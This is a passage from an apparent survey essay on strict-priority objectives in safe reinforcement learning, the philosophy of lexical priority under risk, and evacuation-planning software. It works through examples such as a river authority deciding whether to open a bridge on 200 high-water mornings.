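*LPPG-RL*, by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), extends the idea. At each update, its algorithm considers only directions that worsen no higher-priority objective and looks for the one closest to a lower-priority objective's gradient. Because this search runs many times during training, the algorithm uses a simple iterative method, Dykstra's projection, instead of a general-purpose solver. In a task with one goal, each search took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 goals.

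An update can protect an objective without improving it. The direction (0, 2) in the example does not improve safety, so a dangerous policy would remain dangerous. Qiu and colleagues deal with this by drawing a random number N at each update and considering only the top N objectives. With three objectives, about a third of the updates therefore aim only at the first.

They tested the method on flat maps with a rectangular obstacle between the start and the goal. The objectives, in order of priority, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. The table gives scores on the one-goal map after a million training steps, averaged over ten runs. Higher scores are better, and an obstacle score of 0 means the policy avoided the obstacle.

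| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPPO (Skalse and colleagues) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPA (Tercan and Prabhu) | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPG without the random draws | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and it had by far the lowest goal score. On two other maps with two goals each, LPPO again failed to avoid the obstacle, while LPA avoided it but neglected the lower-ranked goal. LPPG met all four objectives on both maps.

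Under a strict order with no tolerance, however, LPPG comes last in this table, because 98 is less than 100 on the first objective. A program applying that order would have chosen a policy that runs into the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues rank LPPG first because they treat 98 as completing the task, which seems sensible, since two points for staying on the map matter much less than repeated collisions. But their comparison then depends on a threshold, even though they designed the method to avoid hand-tuned ones.

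The evidence is also narrow because all the maps are simple. Qiu and colleagues describe LPPO and LPA as sensitive to thresholds that need repeated tuning, so both methods might score better with more tuning.

### Learning from recorded data

A program that learns from records doesn't need to try anything dangerous itself. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of past states, actions, rewards and costs, which may include unsafe behaviour. Its algorithm first trains a policy to minimise the cost of unsafe events, then trains the same policy to increase reward. In the second phase, a penalty rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds a set limit, so that the policy doesn't unlearn safety. Throughout, the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the records contain no information about what happens after an unfamiliar action.

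Despite its name, the method only partly applies a strict order. In the reward phase, it accepts any policy with a cost below the limit, so the limit works as a constraint. Yang and colleagues judge the results the same way, counting a policy as safe if its cost is below the limit and ignoring how far below.

On that test, LexiSafe stayed below the limit in all 12 simulated tasks, which used robots such as swimmers, cars and drones. Two competing methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, did too. The tasks come from two collections, Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym, and the table shows the averages for each. The cost limit is 1, and higher rewards are better.

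| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Safety Gymnasium: cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Bullet Safety Gym: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward in both collections but used much more of the permitted cost. FISOR had a lower cost in all 12 tasks, so a strict order would rank it above LexiSafe in every one. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, LexiSafe and LSPC-O both scored 0.97 for reward, but LexiSafe's cost was 0.69 and LSPC-O's was 0.10. Treating every policy below the limit as equally safe ignores that difference. Doing so may be harmless if damage begins only at the limit, but not if the cost is a count of injuries.

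A second version handles several ranked safety costs. Yang and colleagues tested it on recorded driving from a simulator, with crashes ranked above speeding and then with the order reversed. In both cases the program brought the first cost under control, then the second, and only then increased its reward. It followed the order even when speeding ranked above crashes, so the method does not protect against a wrong ranking.

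Yang and colleagues also tried weighted sums in the driving task, with a weight of 1 for speeding and between 10 and 5,000 for crashes. No setting was as safe as LexiSafe, and larger crash weights did not reliably reduce the violations. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that moderate weights can reproduce a strict order exactly, but their planner had a known model, while this program had to estimate everything from data. Yang and colleagues tried only a few weights with a single learning algorithm, so the failure may be due as much to the algorithm or the data as to the weights.

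In their theory, the amount by which the program could exceed the cost limit shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. The data needed also grows with the fourth power of how far ahead the program looks. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles that horizon from 100 steps to 200 and multiplies the data needed by 16. These are theoretical bounds, and Yang and colleagues expect them to be pessimistic for deep neural networks.

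The theory also assumes that the records cover every situation the new policy will encounter, which is a serious restriction for emergency systems. A dam's logs may hold decades of ordinary days but only two or three great floods, and the operators may have handled some of those badly. If the records contain no safe response to an extreme flood, a program that has to stay close to them is unlikely to find one.

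### Goals that nobody can rank

Every method described so far needs a complete ranking of the objectives. But people who agree that lives come first may still disagree about whether keeping the power on matters more than keeping the main road open. A rulebook (Censi et al., 2019) ranks some rules above others but may leave some pairs unranked.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reinforcement learning in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives* (not the paper by Shakerinava and colleagues with the same main title). They call their framework a Preordered Multi-Objective MDP (Markov decision process). An MDP is the usual mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. A preorder is a consistent ranking that can leave some items unranked against each other.

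In their scheme, one action dominates another if it is better on some objective and every objective on which it is worse ranks below one on which it is better. Two actions are incomparable if each is better on a different objective and neither objective outranks the other.

Suppose lives come first in a flood, power supply and road access come second with no ranking between them, and cost comes last. The figures are invented:

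| Plan | Expected deaths | Homes without power | Hours the road is closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 5,000 | 2 | $9m |
| Q | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | $4m |
| R | 0.02 | 6,000 | 12 | $1m |
| S | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

S loses to every other plan because it is more dangerous. R loses to both P and Q because it is worse for power and for the road, and its low cost can't make up for that. P and Q are incomparable because P is better for the road and Q is better for power. Q costs $5m less, but that doesn't decide between them because cost ranks below both power and the road.

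The order therefore leaves two plans, and someone or something outside it has to choose between them. If there is time, the program can show both to a person and explain why it can't rank them. With a complete order, the program would have picked one without alerting anyone that the ranking was in dispute. During a flash flood nobody may be available to answer, so the designers need a further rule for that case, which can bring back the ranking they had hoped to avoid.

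Abouelazm and colleagues also address the kind of paralysis that LDQN's result in GridNav suggests. They warn that applying strict priority to noisy estimates can make a car choose a negligible gain in clearance over significant progress, and so stand still. Their program therefore uses a separate tolerance for each objective. It goes through the objectives from highest to lowest priority, using each one to narrow down the actions that the higher ones have not ruled out, and always leaves at least one action.

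To compare two actions on one objective, the program estimates a range of outcomes for each, from the unluckiest to the luckiest. It then builds an ideal profile from the best outcome that any action achieves at each level of luck, and scores each action by its average distance from that profile. Abouelazm and colleagues present this method as using the full distribution of outcomes instead of a single statistic such as the average.

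However, if the program scales all outcomes for an objective in the same way, the formula only compares the actions' averages. No action can beat the ideal profile at any level of luck, so an action's average distance from the profile is the profile's average minus the action's average. The profile's average cancels out when the program subtracts one action's score from the other's.

For example, suppose there are ten equally likely levels of luck. Action A causes no harm at nine of them and a harm of 10 at the unluckiest, while action B causes a harm of 1 at all ten. The ideal profile has no harm at nine levels and a harm of 1 at the unluckiest. A differs from that profile by 9 at one level, and B differs from it by 1 at nine levels. Both have an average distance of 0.9, so the program ranks them equally.

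Abouelazm and colleagues report that their method had higher success rates and fewer collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, than two learners that use a single reward. If the comparison does reduce to averages, the improvement probably comes from the ranking and the tolerances, and the method gives no extra weight to rare disasters. Designers who want to avoid A's one-in-ten disaster would need a measure such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth, A scores 10 and B scores 1.

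## The argument that strict priority fails under uncertainty

Many of the learning systems' difficulties came from poor estimates, but several philosophers argue that strict priority would fail even for someone who knew every probability exactly. They call it lexical priority and take their examples from ethics. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may break a promise, whatever good would come of it, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person. Throughout *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith uses the plainer example that no number of mild headaches could justify taking a life.

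These principles are about choices whose results are known. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such absolute rules fail when results are uncertain. Huemer extended the argument in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) to every theory that ranks one good or duty above any amount of another.

### Three answers to a small chance

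Suppose a river authority must decide, on each of 200 mornings of high water, whether to open a low bridge. Opening it carries a 0.5% chance that one person drowns, and the risks are independent from one morning to the next. Closing it endangers nobody but sends 5,000 commuters on a long detour. Life has strict priority over convenience, so the authority would have to close the bridge if it knew that somebody would drown. Huemer considers three natural answers for cases where the authority doesn't know.

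Under an any-chance rule, the authority closes the bridge whenever the probability of a death is above zero. It would therefore close the bridge on all 200 mornings, even if the risk were one in a billion. Huemer objects that almost any action has some chance of breaking almost any duty. For example, people can't rule out having made a promise and forgotten it, so if they must avoid every chance of breaking a promise, whatever they do is wrong. Convenience would also matter only when options carried exactly the same risk, which is rare.

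Under a certainty rule, life has strict priority only when a death is certain. If the probability is any lower, the authority may open the bridge as long as enough commuters benefit. But almost nothing is certain, so the priority would rarely apply. Huemer illustrates this with Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor who accepts this might feel bound to support an art school before helping people whose lives are barely worth living. But no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece, so under a certainty rule Parfit's ranking would never affect where the money goes.

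One compromise is a threshold rule, which gives life strict priority only when the probability of a death exceeds a set level, just as an earthquake alert might go out only when predicted shaking exceeds a set level. With a 1% threshold, the authority may open the bridge on any given morning, because the risk of a death is only 0.5%.

### Two hundred permitted mornings

The chance that nobody drowns on a given morning is 0.995. The chance of at least one death over n mornings is therefore

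1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Mornings with the bridge open | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | just under 1% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 63% |

The total risk passes the threshold on the third morning, and over the whole season the authority can expect one death on average. Although the danger is the same either way, the authority must keep the bridge closed if it treats the season as a single decision, but may open it every time if it treats each morning as a separate decision. The risk then adds up, as a small tolerance does for a learning system.

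Huemer argues that this breaks a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is acceptable to do A whether or not you do B, and acceptable to do B whether or not you do A, then it is acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one action changes the effect of the other. In his example, a bomb technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off. The bridge case is different because opening the bridge on Monday makes it no more dangerous on Tuesday.

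A rule that forbids an act when the risk of wrongdoing is above a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, which philosophers call the agglomeration problem. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, recounts Jackson and Smith's original example, in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The sniper's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others but forbids killing someone who is causing the danger innocently. Each skier's chance of being innocent is slightly below the threshold, so the sniper may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so the sniper may not shoot both. If the sniper could hit both with one bullet, the rule would seem to forbid that shot but permit two separate shots that kill the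 same people.

One response is to apply the threshold to the running total of risk. The authority would then open the bridge on two mornings and close it on the other 198. Huemer objects that a running total would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they would almost certainly convict somebody innocent. If each jury counted only the risks it had taken itself, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt and another 99%, because the second had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Similarly, commuters at the bridge would face a detour on the third morning because of risks taken on the first two, even if nobody had drowned.

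Another way out is to limit the risk to each person and ignore the total. If the 5,000 commuters share the danger equally, each has about a 0.02% chance of drowning over the season, far below 1%, and the authority may open the bridge every morning. Huemer tests this idea on a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, with a limit of 10% on the risk to any innocent person:

- shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent
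- bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are all innocent with a probability of 10% and all enemy fighters otherwise
- let a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it

Only the shooting exposes an individual to more than the permitted risk, so the soldier may destroy a city but may not fire the single shot.

Huemer's own solution is to replace lexical priority with a finite weight. If a certain death counts for W, a death with probability p counts for p × W. Opening the bridge for one morning then adds 0.005 expected deaths and opening it for 200 mornings adds one, while the benefit to commuters also grows 200-fold. Opening it for the season is therefore justified exactly when opening it each morning is. But a large enough number of detours would then outweigh a certain death, which supporters of lexical priority deny. Huemer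 argues that they need a rule for uncertain deaths, and he sees no evidence for their position that would justify the difficulties it brings, but he doesn't prove them wrong about certain deaths.

### The axiom behind the problem

The dispute has a precise counterpart in expected utility theory, which concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the theory, as Shakerinava and colleagues set it out, has three axioms besides continuity, the one that strict priority rejects:

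- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The exchange rate between lives and lesser goods comes from continuity, the assumption that some gamble between a good and a bad outcome is exactly as attractive as a middling one. Suppose a detour is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten-million chance of death. If a crossing with no detour and no death scores 0 and a detour scores −1, a death must score −10 million. If every detour counts the same, ten million and one detours are worse than a death. Anyone who thinks that no number of detours could outweigh a death must therefore accept that no chance of death, however small, is exactly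 as bad as a detour.

Defenders of continuity point out that people accept such chances all the time. Martin Smith quotes an example from Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Many people think they would refuse any gamble that could either win them $10 or kill them, however small the chance of death, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

Hausner's theorem shows that without continuity, the scores may be lists that the decision-maker compares entry by entry, starting with the first. Each entry is a probability-weighted average, as in the ordinary theory. In the bridge example, the first entry counts deaths and the second counts detours, both as negative numbers. Opening the bridge scores (−0.005, 0) and closing it scores (0, −5,000), so closing ranks higher because its first entry is higher.

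In the ordinary theory, scores are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In Hausner's lists, any multiple of a higher entry can also be added to a lower one without changing any decision, because the lower entry matters only when the options tie on the higher ones. The authority could add a million detours to the second entry for each expected death and still make the same choices, so the lists contain no exchange rate between deaths and detours.

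Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. They add an axiom called memorylessness, under which past events don't affect preferences about future ones, and derive a formula for the value of an event e followed by a sequence τ:

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(τ)

Here r(e) is a list of rewards for the event, one for each priority, and Γ(e) is a matrix that acts as the discount factor. The matrix can let a higher entry affect a lower one but never the reverse. If the authority discounts nothing, opening the bridge all season scores (−1, 0) and closing it scores (0, −1,000,000), so the authority should close the bridge, just as it should on each morning alone. The theory avoids the agglomeration problem only because it accepts the any-chance rule.

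A threshold conflicts with independence as well as continuity, so giving up continuity is not enough to justify one. Suppose the river is high one morning and opening the bridge carries a 2% risk, so a threshold of 1% requires the authority to close it. Now suppose the authority has to decide the evening before, when there is a 75% chance that the river will fall overnight. If the river falls, the bridge will open safely whatever the authority decided. The plan to open therefore carries a risk of only 0.5%, and the threshold allows it. The possible fall in the river affects both plans in the same way, yet it changes which one the authority may choose. If the authority plans to open and the river is still high in the morning, it will have to reverse its decision.

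### Leaving small risks out

An early way to model lexical priority was to give a death infinite disvalue. Martin Smith shows why this fails, using the example of a doctor who must choose between three medicines. The patient will die without treatment, and the medicines have a 20%, a 1% and a tiny chance of causing a fatal reaction. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so all three medicines are equally bad and the doctor may give any of them. Smith calls this the problem of permissiveness, a name he credits to Lee-Stronach. Hausner's lists solve it, since −0.2, −0.01 and a tiny negative number are easy to rank. They don't solve what Lee-Stronach calls the problem of risk, which is that any chance of death still outweighs any number of headaches. Somebody who accepts the lists couldn't justify driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive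 carries some risk of death.

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that lexical priority can still give satisfactory guidance. According to Martin Smith, Lee-Stronach combines ranked lists with a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which the decision-maker ignores an outcome. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the time available. With a threshold of 1%, the authority ignores the drowning in each morning's decision and opens the bridge.

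Lee-Stronach thus accepts a threshold rule, and its result for the whole season depends on how the authority lists the outcomes. If "somebody drowns" is one outcome, its probability is 63%, and the authority must close the bridge. If the authority lists each possible combination of fatal mornings separately, none has a probability above 0.2%, while the chance that nobody drowns is 37%, so the authority would ignore every fatal outcome and keep the bridge open all season.

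A fine enough description can put every outcome of an action below the probability threshold, leaving the decision-maker with nothing to compare. Lee-Stronach avoids this by judging each outcome's probability relative to that of the most likely outcome. This doesn't help at the bridge, because each fatal combination is still at most about 0.5% as likely as a season without deaths.

The trouble can also arise when the facts themselves require different lists of outcomes. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 civilians. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. If outcomes with a probability below 0.3% are ignored, Boris must cancel his test because his single harmful outcome has a probability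 of 0.4%. Doris has two harmful outcomes of 0.2% each, so she ignores both and launches.

Barrington also objects that people who ignore small risks have no reason to make them smaller. Suppose a warning light costing one dollar would cut the risk at the bridge from 0.5% to 0.05%. An authority that ignores every risk below 1% would see no difference in safety and would not buy the light.

Martin Smith still allows some risks to be ignored, but judges them by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a sound car, calls for an explanation, such as tampered brakes. Drawing the one poisoned pill from a pile of a billion does not, because every pill was equally likely to be drawn. On this view, it is permissible to drive to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, but not to give the friend a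 random pill from that pile, even if the drive is more likely to kill somebody. Martin Smith uses the same distinction to answer the $10 example. Being killed by a car while crossing a street is abnormal, whereas losing a lottery is not, so accepting the first risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting the second.

In his model, the most normal outcomes have rank 0 and less normal ones have higher ranks. The rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the two ranks. Dividing an outcome into parts makes the probabilities smaller, but at least one part keeps the rank of the whole. A finer description therefore can't make a risk disappear in this model, although it did for Doris.

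Whether the authority must close the bridge now depends on how people might drown. If high water sometimes sweeps cars away in the ordinary course of events, a death needs no special explanation, so the authority must close the bridge every morning, however small the probability, as under the any-chance rule. If somebody could drown only after something like a lorry crashing through the railing, a death may be abnormal enough to ignore. The authority may then ignore the possibility over the whole season too, because "somebody drowns on some morning" has the same rank as the least abnormal of the individual deaths.

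Either way, the mornings and the season are judged alike, so the agglomeration problem disappears. But in the second case the authority is permitted to ignore a 63% chance of a death. Martin Smith is troubled that his model can treat a highly probable outcome as negligible. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, and he stresses that people are permitted but not required to ignore such risks.

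### Limiting the lesser good

In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach gives up fixed thresholds. He proves that no rule can meet four conditions together if it judges an act only by that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities. To meet them, a rule must always give a verdict, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and treat the same acts alike however they are described. The proof assumes that the value of one feature of an act doesn't depend on its other features. The 200 mornings illustrate the problem, since such a rule permits each one but forbids them as a group.

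Lee-Stronach defends two alternatives. One is to use ranked lists with no threshold, which means accepting the any-chance rule. He concedes that any prospect of doing right, however slight, then takes priority over any prospect of doing good. He argues that doing good has moral value only if one first respects other people, so benefits can only break ties. The lists permit a risk only when every option is risky, and then only the smallest one. Closing the bridge carries no risk, so the authority closes it on all 200 mornings. Huemer considers this result absurdly demanding, while Lee-Stronach thinks it follows from taking seriously the condition that respect comes first.

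The other alternative, which Lazar and Lee-Stronach explored in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), is to cap the total value of the lesser good. Each further benefit adds less than the one before, and the sum never reaches the cap. Barrington illustrates this with a duty violation worth −10 million and a cap of 1,000 on all other benefits. No benefit can then justify a risk of violation above one in 10,000, even though the decision-maker is still just maximising expected value.

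Scoring a death at −100 and keeping the total value of all avoided detours below 1 reproduces the 1% threshold at the bridge. Opening the bridge on one morning lowers the expected score by 0.5. If sparing 5,000 people a detour is worth 0.6, the authority opens it. A second opening would then add less than 0.4, which is too little to offset another reduction of 0.5. The authority therefore opens the bridge on one morning and keeps it closed on the other 199, whether it considers the mornings separately or together.

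Bounded value therefore works like a threshold but stays consistent over the season. But the commuters on the second morning lose as much time as those on the first, and their loss counts for less only because other people have already benefited. Martin Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing, and Lee-Stronach agrees that it needs a justification. A separate limit for each morning would treat the commuters equally, but the avoided detours could then be worth up to 200 over the season, which is more than a certain death.

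Barrington adds that the method has trouble with several ranks of duty. He imagines the president of a charity who will save five million lives by going to work. Taking one of his cars would save one more life on the way but cost an extra dollar. If the value of saving lives has an upper limit, five million lives may bring the total so close to it that one more life counts for less than the dollar.

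### Judging one choice at a time

Under Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, decision-makers first give each outcome a duty value, which measures how well they have kept their duties, and rule out every act whose expected duty value is too low. They then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. The first step resembles a fixed limit on expected deaths. But Barrington also requires his rule to favour the safer of two otherwise identical acts, so the second step has to give risks some weight even below the limit. The authority would then have a reason to buy the warning light.

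If a death has a duty value of −1 and the filter removes anything below −0.01, opening the bridge for one morning scores −0.005 and passes, but opening it for the whole season scores −1 and fails. The filter produces the same conflict as the threshold rule. Barrington lists cumulative filtration among his refinements. If that means filtering a running total, two mornings use up the whole allowance, and the method is open to Huemer's objection about criminal trials.

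Tarsney also accepts a threshold, but he tries to derive it from a principle that is hard to dispute. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance of winning $2. Economists say the tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, and Tarsney argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose a dominated option.

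He assumes that fulfilling an absolute duty is better than any ordinary good and that violating one is worse than any ordinary harm. The possible results at the bridge, from worst to best, are therefore a drowning, a needless detour, a safe crossing, and a closure that prevents a drowning. The table compares the options when the authority decides for one morning and when it decides for a whole season at once.

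| Choice | Chance of a needless detour or better | Chance of a safe crossing or better | Chance of preventing a drowning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close for one morning | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Open for one morning | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Close for the season | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| Open for the season | 37% | 37% | 0% |

Closing does not dominate opening for a single morning, because opening is much more likely to lead to a safe crossing or better. Over the season, closing is better in every column. The result changes after 139 mornings, when the chance of a drowning reaches 50%.

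A 50% threshold is far too high for matters of life and death, because it would allow the authority to open the bridge on a single morning with a 49% chance of a drowning. Tarsney remarks that a judge who might be punishing an innocent person can't stop worrying just because the chance of innocence is 49%. He presents dominance as a minimum to which people may add stricter principles, and he notes that uncertainty about the other consequences of a choice can lower the threshold.

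He answers the agglomeration problem by arguing that absolute duties apply to individual choices. A series of choices has no separate chance of wrongdoing to compare with a threshold, so if each of the 200 openings is permissible, the whole season is too. He extends this to the sniper who can hit both skiers with one bullet. As long as the sniper could also have shot either skier alone, the sniper makes two choices, even if a single movement carries out both.

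Tarsney tests this answer with a chain of small steps. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do the same, and one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime. That person may also do it all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that triggers them all. The next step replaces the separate buttons with the master button alone. The last steps link the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and then reveal their names. Anyone who accepts every step has agreed to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

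An absolutist therefore has to reject at least one step, and Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the step that removes the separate buttons. On that view, an authority that can decide each morning may open the bridge 200 times, but one whose gate has only one setting for the whole season must keep it closed, even though opening the bridge 200 times carries the same 63% chance that somebody drowns in both cases.

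## Evacuation planners and the choice of what to count

In the bridge example, the river authority knew the chance of a drowning. Software that plans an evacuation usually has no such figure. It works with quantities it can calculate, such as the length of a corridor, the queue at a door or the number of people who have left the building. Its designers have to choose one of these to stand for lives saved. If they choose badly, the software can give that measure strict priority and still send people into danger.

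### Three goals for one burning building

*Emergency and Normal Navigation in Confined Spaces* (Bi, 2013) describes a system that guides people out of a burning building. Sensors report the fire, small data packets explore the possible routes, and a computer at each junction scores the routes using a formula called a goal function. Signs or portable devices then direct people along the route with the lowest score.

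The basic goal function measures distance, multiplying the length of each corridor by 1 if it is clear and by a very large number if it is on fire. With a multiplier of 1,000, a clear route of 60 metres scores 60 and a burning one of 20 metres scores 20,000, so the system sends people through fire only when every route is burning. This is the large-weight shortcut to a strict order, and it takes effect when a sensor detects fire. Otherwise, the formula finds the shortest route.

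Bi points out that people differ in how easily they move and how well they withstand smoke, and adds three more goal functions.

| Goal | Intended for | What raises a route's score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People with normal mobility | Walking time, predicted queues, and existing queues that will still be there on arrival |
| Energy | Wheelchairs and robots | Distance, turns, and braking in congestion |
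| Safety | Sick people and children | Distance, and reaching a junction after the fire is due there |

The energy goal exists because a flat battery can kill someone in an electric wheelchair. In Bi's experiments, a wheelchair uses 1 unit of energy per centimetre, 2 per degree of turn and 50 each time it brakes, so a right-angled turn uses as much energy as travelling 1.8 metres.

The formula's time and safety goals use the fire-adjusted distance, but the energy goal, as Bi writes it, uses the plain distance and has no term for fire. A short, straight, empty corridor would therefore get the best energy score even if it were burning. Battery charge affects a wheelchair user's chance of survival but is a poor measure of that chance. A safer design would rule out burning routes first and compare energy only among the rest.

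Even the safety goal is a weighted sum. Its calculation uses the predicted time at which the fire will reach each junction and, if a child would get there later, adds a penalty proportional to the delay. Suppose the penalty is 2 points per second and the child would arrive 15 seconds after the fire. While the corridor is still clear, this adds 30 points, the same as 30 extra metres of walking. An otherwise identical route that avoids the fire but is 40 metres longer would therefore score worse.

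Bi tested the goals in simulated evacuations of three floors of a university building. The safety goal left people in better average health than the distance goal did for every crowd size from 30 to 120. But it also caused more congestion, because it chose routes that would be safest later instead of those safest at the time. The energy goal saved energy with up to 90 people, but with 120 the distance goal did slightly better.

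An earlier set of runs showed a problem with measuring distance. Guidance helped when the building held few people. About 10% of those without it died, because they took the shortest route and turned back only when they met the fire. With 120 people, however, those without guidance survived more often than those with it, because the distance score didn't include crowding and the system sent too many people along the same short routes.

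### Minutes on the ramp

Crowding is also the main difficulty on a freeway, where an evacuation can bring more traffic than the road can carry. *Linear programming based evacuation models for a controlled freeway* (He, 2020) considers how to manage this with ramp metering, which limits how many vehicles enter at each on-ramp so that traffic on the main road keeps moving.

A common traffic objective is to minimise the total time drivers spend. He's first model measures this by adding up the time from the start of the evacuation until each vehicle leaves its ramp. That is correct only if everybody is already waiting at a ramp when the evacuation begins. When people arrive over time, this objective is improper according to He, who replaces it with total waiting time, counted from when each driver reaches the ramp. A driver who arrives 40 minutes into the evacuation and leaves 5 minutes later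 counts as 45 minutes under the first objective and 5 under the second.

If the plan can't change when drivers arrive, both totals rank the plans identically, because those 40 minutes are the same under every plan. The new rules that He adds matter more than the replacement: no ramp can release vehicles that haven't arrived, and no queue may outgrow the available space.

He also gives each ramp a weight, so that waiting on a ramp with a bus lane, or on one close to the danger, can count for more. In an example with five ramps and 180 vehicles, he raised the weight of ramp 2 from 1 to 10 to let its buses leave earlier. The departure tables imply that waiting on that ramp fell from 40 vehicle-intervals to 14, where one vehicle-interval is one vehicle waiting for one time step. Drivers on ramp 4 waited longer instead. The total for all five ramps did not change, and the last vehicle still departed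 in the 14th interval. Several plans tied on total waiting time, so the weight only broke the tie, as the lower objectives do in Barcelona's sewers.

When a computer minimises the weighted total, a larger weight gives a ramp higher priority, but He states the opposite in the written advice on weights. Suppose a bus with a weight of 10 and a car with a weight of 1 are waiting, and one vehicle can leave in each interval. Sending the bus first scores 10 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 12, and sending the car first scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 21, so the computer sends the bus first. Planners who followed the advice and gave their buses a small weight would send them last. The numerical examples in He's own work use a maximising version of the formula, with larger weights for higher priority, and work as intended.

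In He's model, waiting time stands in for danger. This is reasonable if every minute on every ramp is equally risky; otherwise, the weights have to account for the difference. In one test, He gave the ramps weights of 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, rising towards the upstream end, so that vehicles farthest from the exit left earlier.

The road capacities and queue lengths, by contrast, are constraints. The bottleneck in the example is the stretch of road that carries traffic from all five ramps. When He cut its capacity from 14 vehicles per interval to 13.8, no plan could satisfy every limit. A real evacuation would still have to go ahead, so somebody would have to decide which limit to relax, perhaps by letting queues spill onto the surrounding streets.

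### Getting out or staying unharmed

Counting minutes or departures makes sense when people are safer once they have left. During a shooting, trying to leave may be more dangerous than hiding. *An Optimized Evacuation Plan for an Active-Shooter Situation Constrained by Network Capacity* (Lavalle-Rivera, Ramesh and Chakraborty, 2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical plans.

| Plan | Escaped | Casualties | Safe inside |
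|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Less aggressive | 60% | 10% | 30% |

A designer who puts maximizing escapes first picks the aggressive plan, because 75 people escape rather than 60, while one who puts minimizing casualties first picks the other, because it has 10 casualties rather than 25. Both can claim to put life first and may apply their order perfectly, yet the aggressive plan harms 15 more people in every hundred. Counting escapes treats someone hiding safely behind a locked door the same as a casualty, since neither has left the building.

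For this reason, Lavalle-Rivera and colleagues place little emphasis on escapes and aim to minimise casualties and time in the shooter's line of sight. But their algorithm, C-CASTERS, doesn't rank these goals above escape. It uses reinforcement learning to find routes through a school, based on where each person is, where the shooter was last seen and how many seconds have passed. It assumes the shooter moves at random, works out how likely he is to be in each place at each second, and treats everything in his line of sight as dangerous. A person earns a reward R for reaching an exit and loses the same amount for coming within the shooter's range. Staying at least as well protected, or moving closer to an exit, earns 1 point, and any other move loses 1.

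Safety is therefore a weighted term, and one escape offsets one casualty. The aggressive plan earns 75R − 25R = 50R, and the other earns 60R − 10R = 50R. Because these totals tie, the one-point rewards determine which plan scores higher.

The one-point rewards also explain why the size of R matters. Suppose somebody can hide in perfect safety for five steps until the shooting ends, or run for an exit with an 80% chance of escaping and a 20% chance of being shot. Hiding earns 5 points. Running earns 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R on average, which is 3.6 points if R is 6 and 8.4 if R is 14. The program would therefore recommend hiding if R is 6 and running if R is 14, whereas a strict priority order with avoiding casualties at the top would recommend hiding in both cases.

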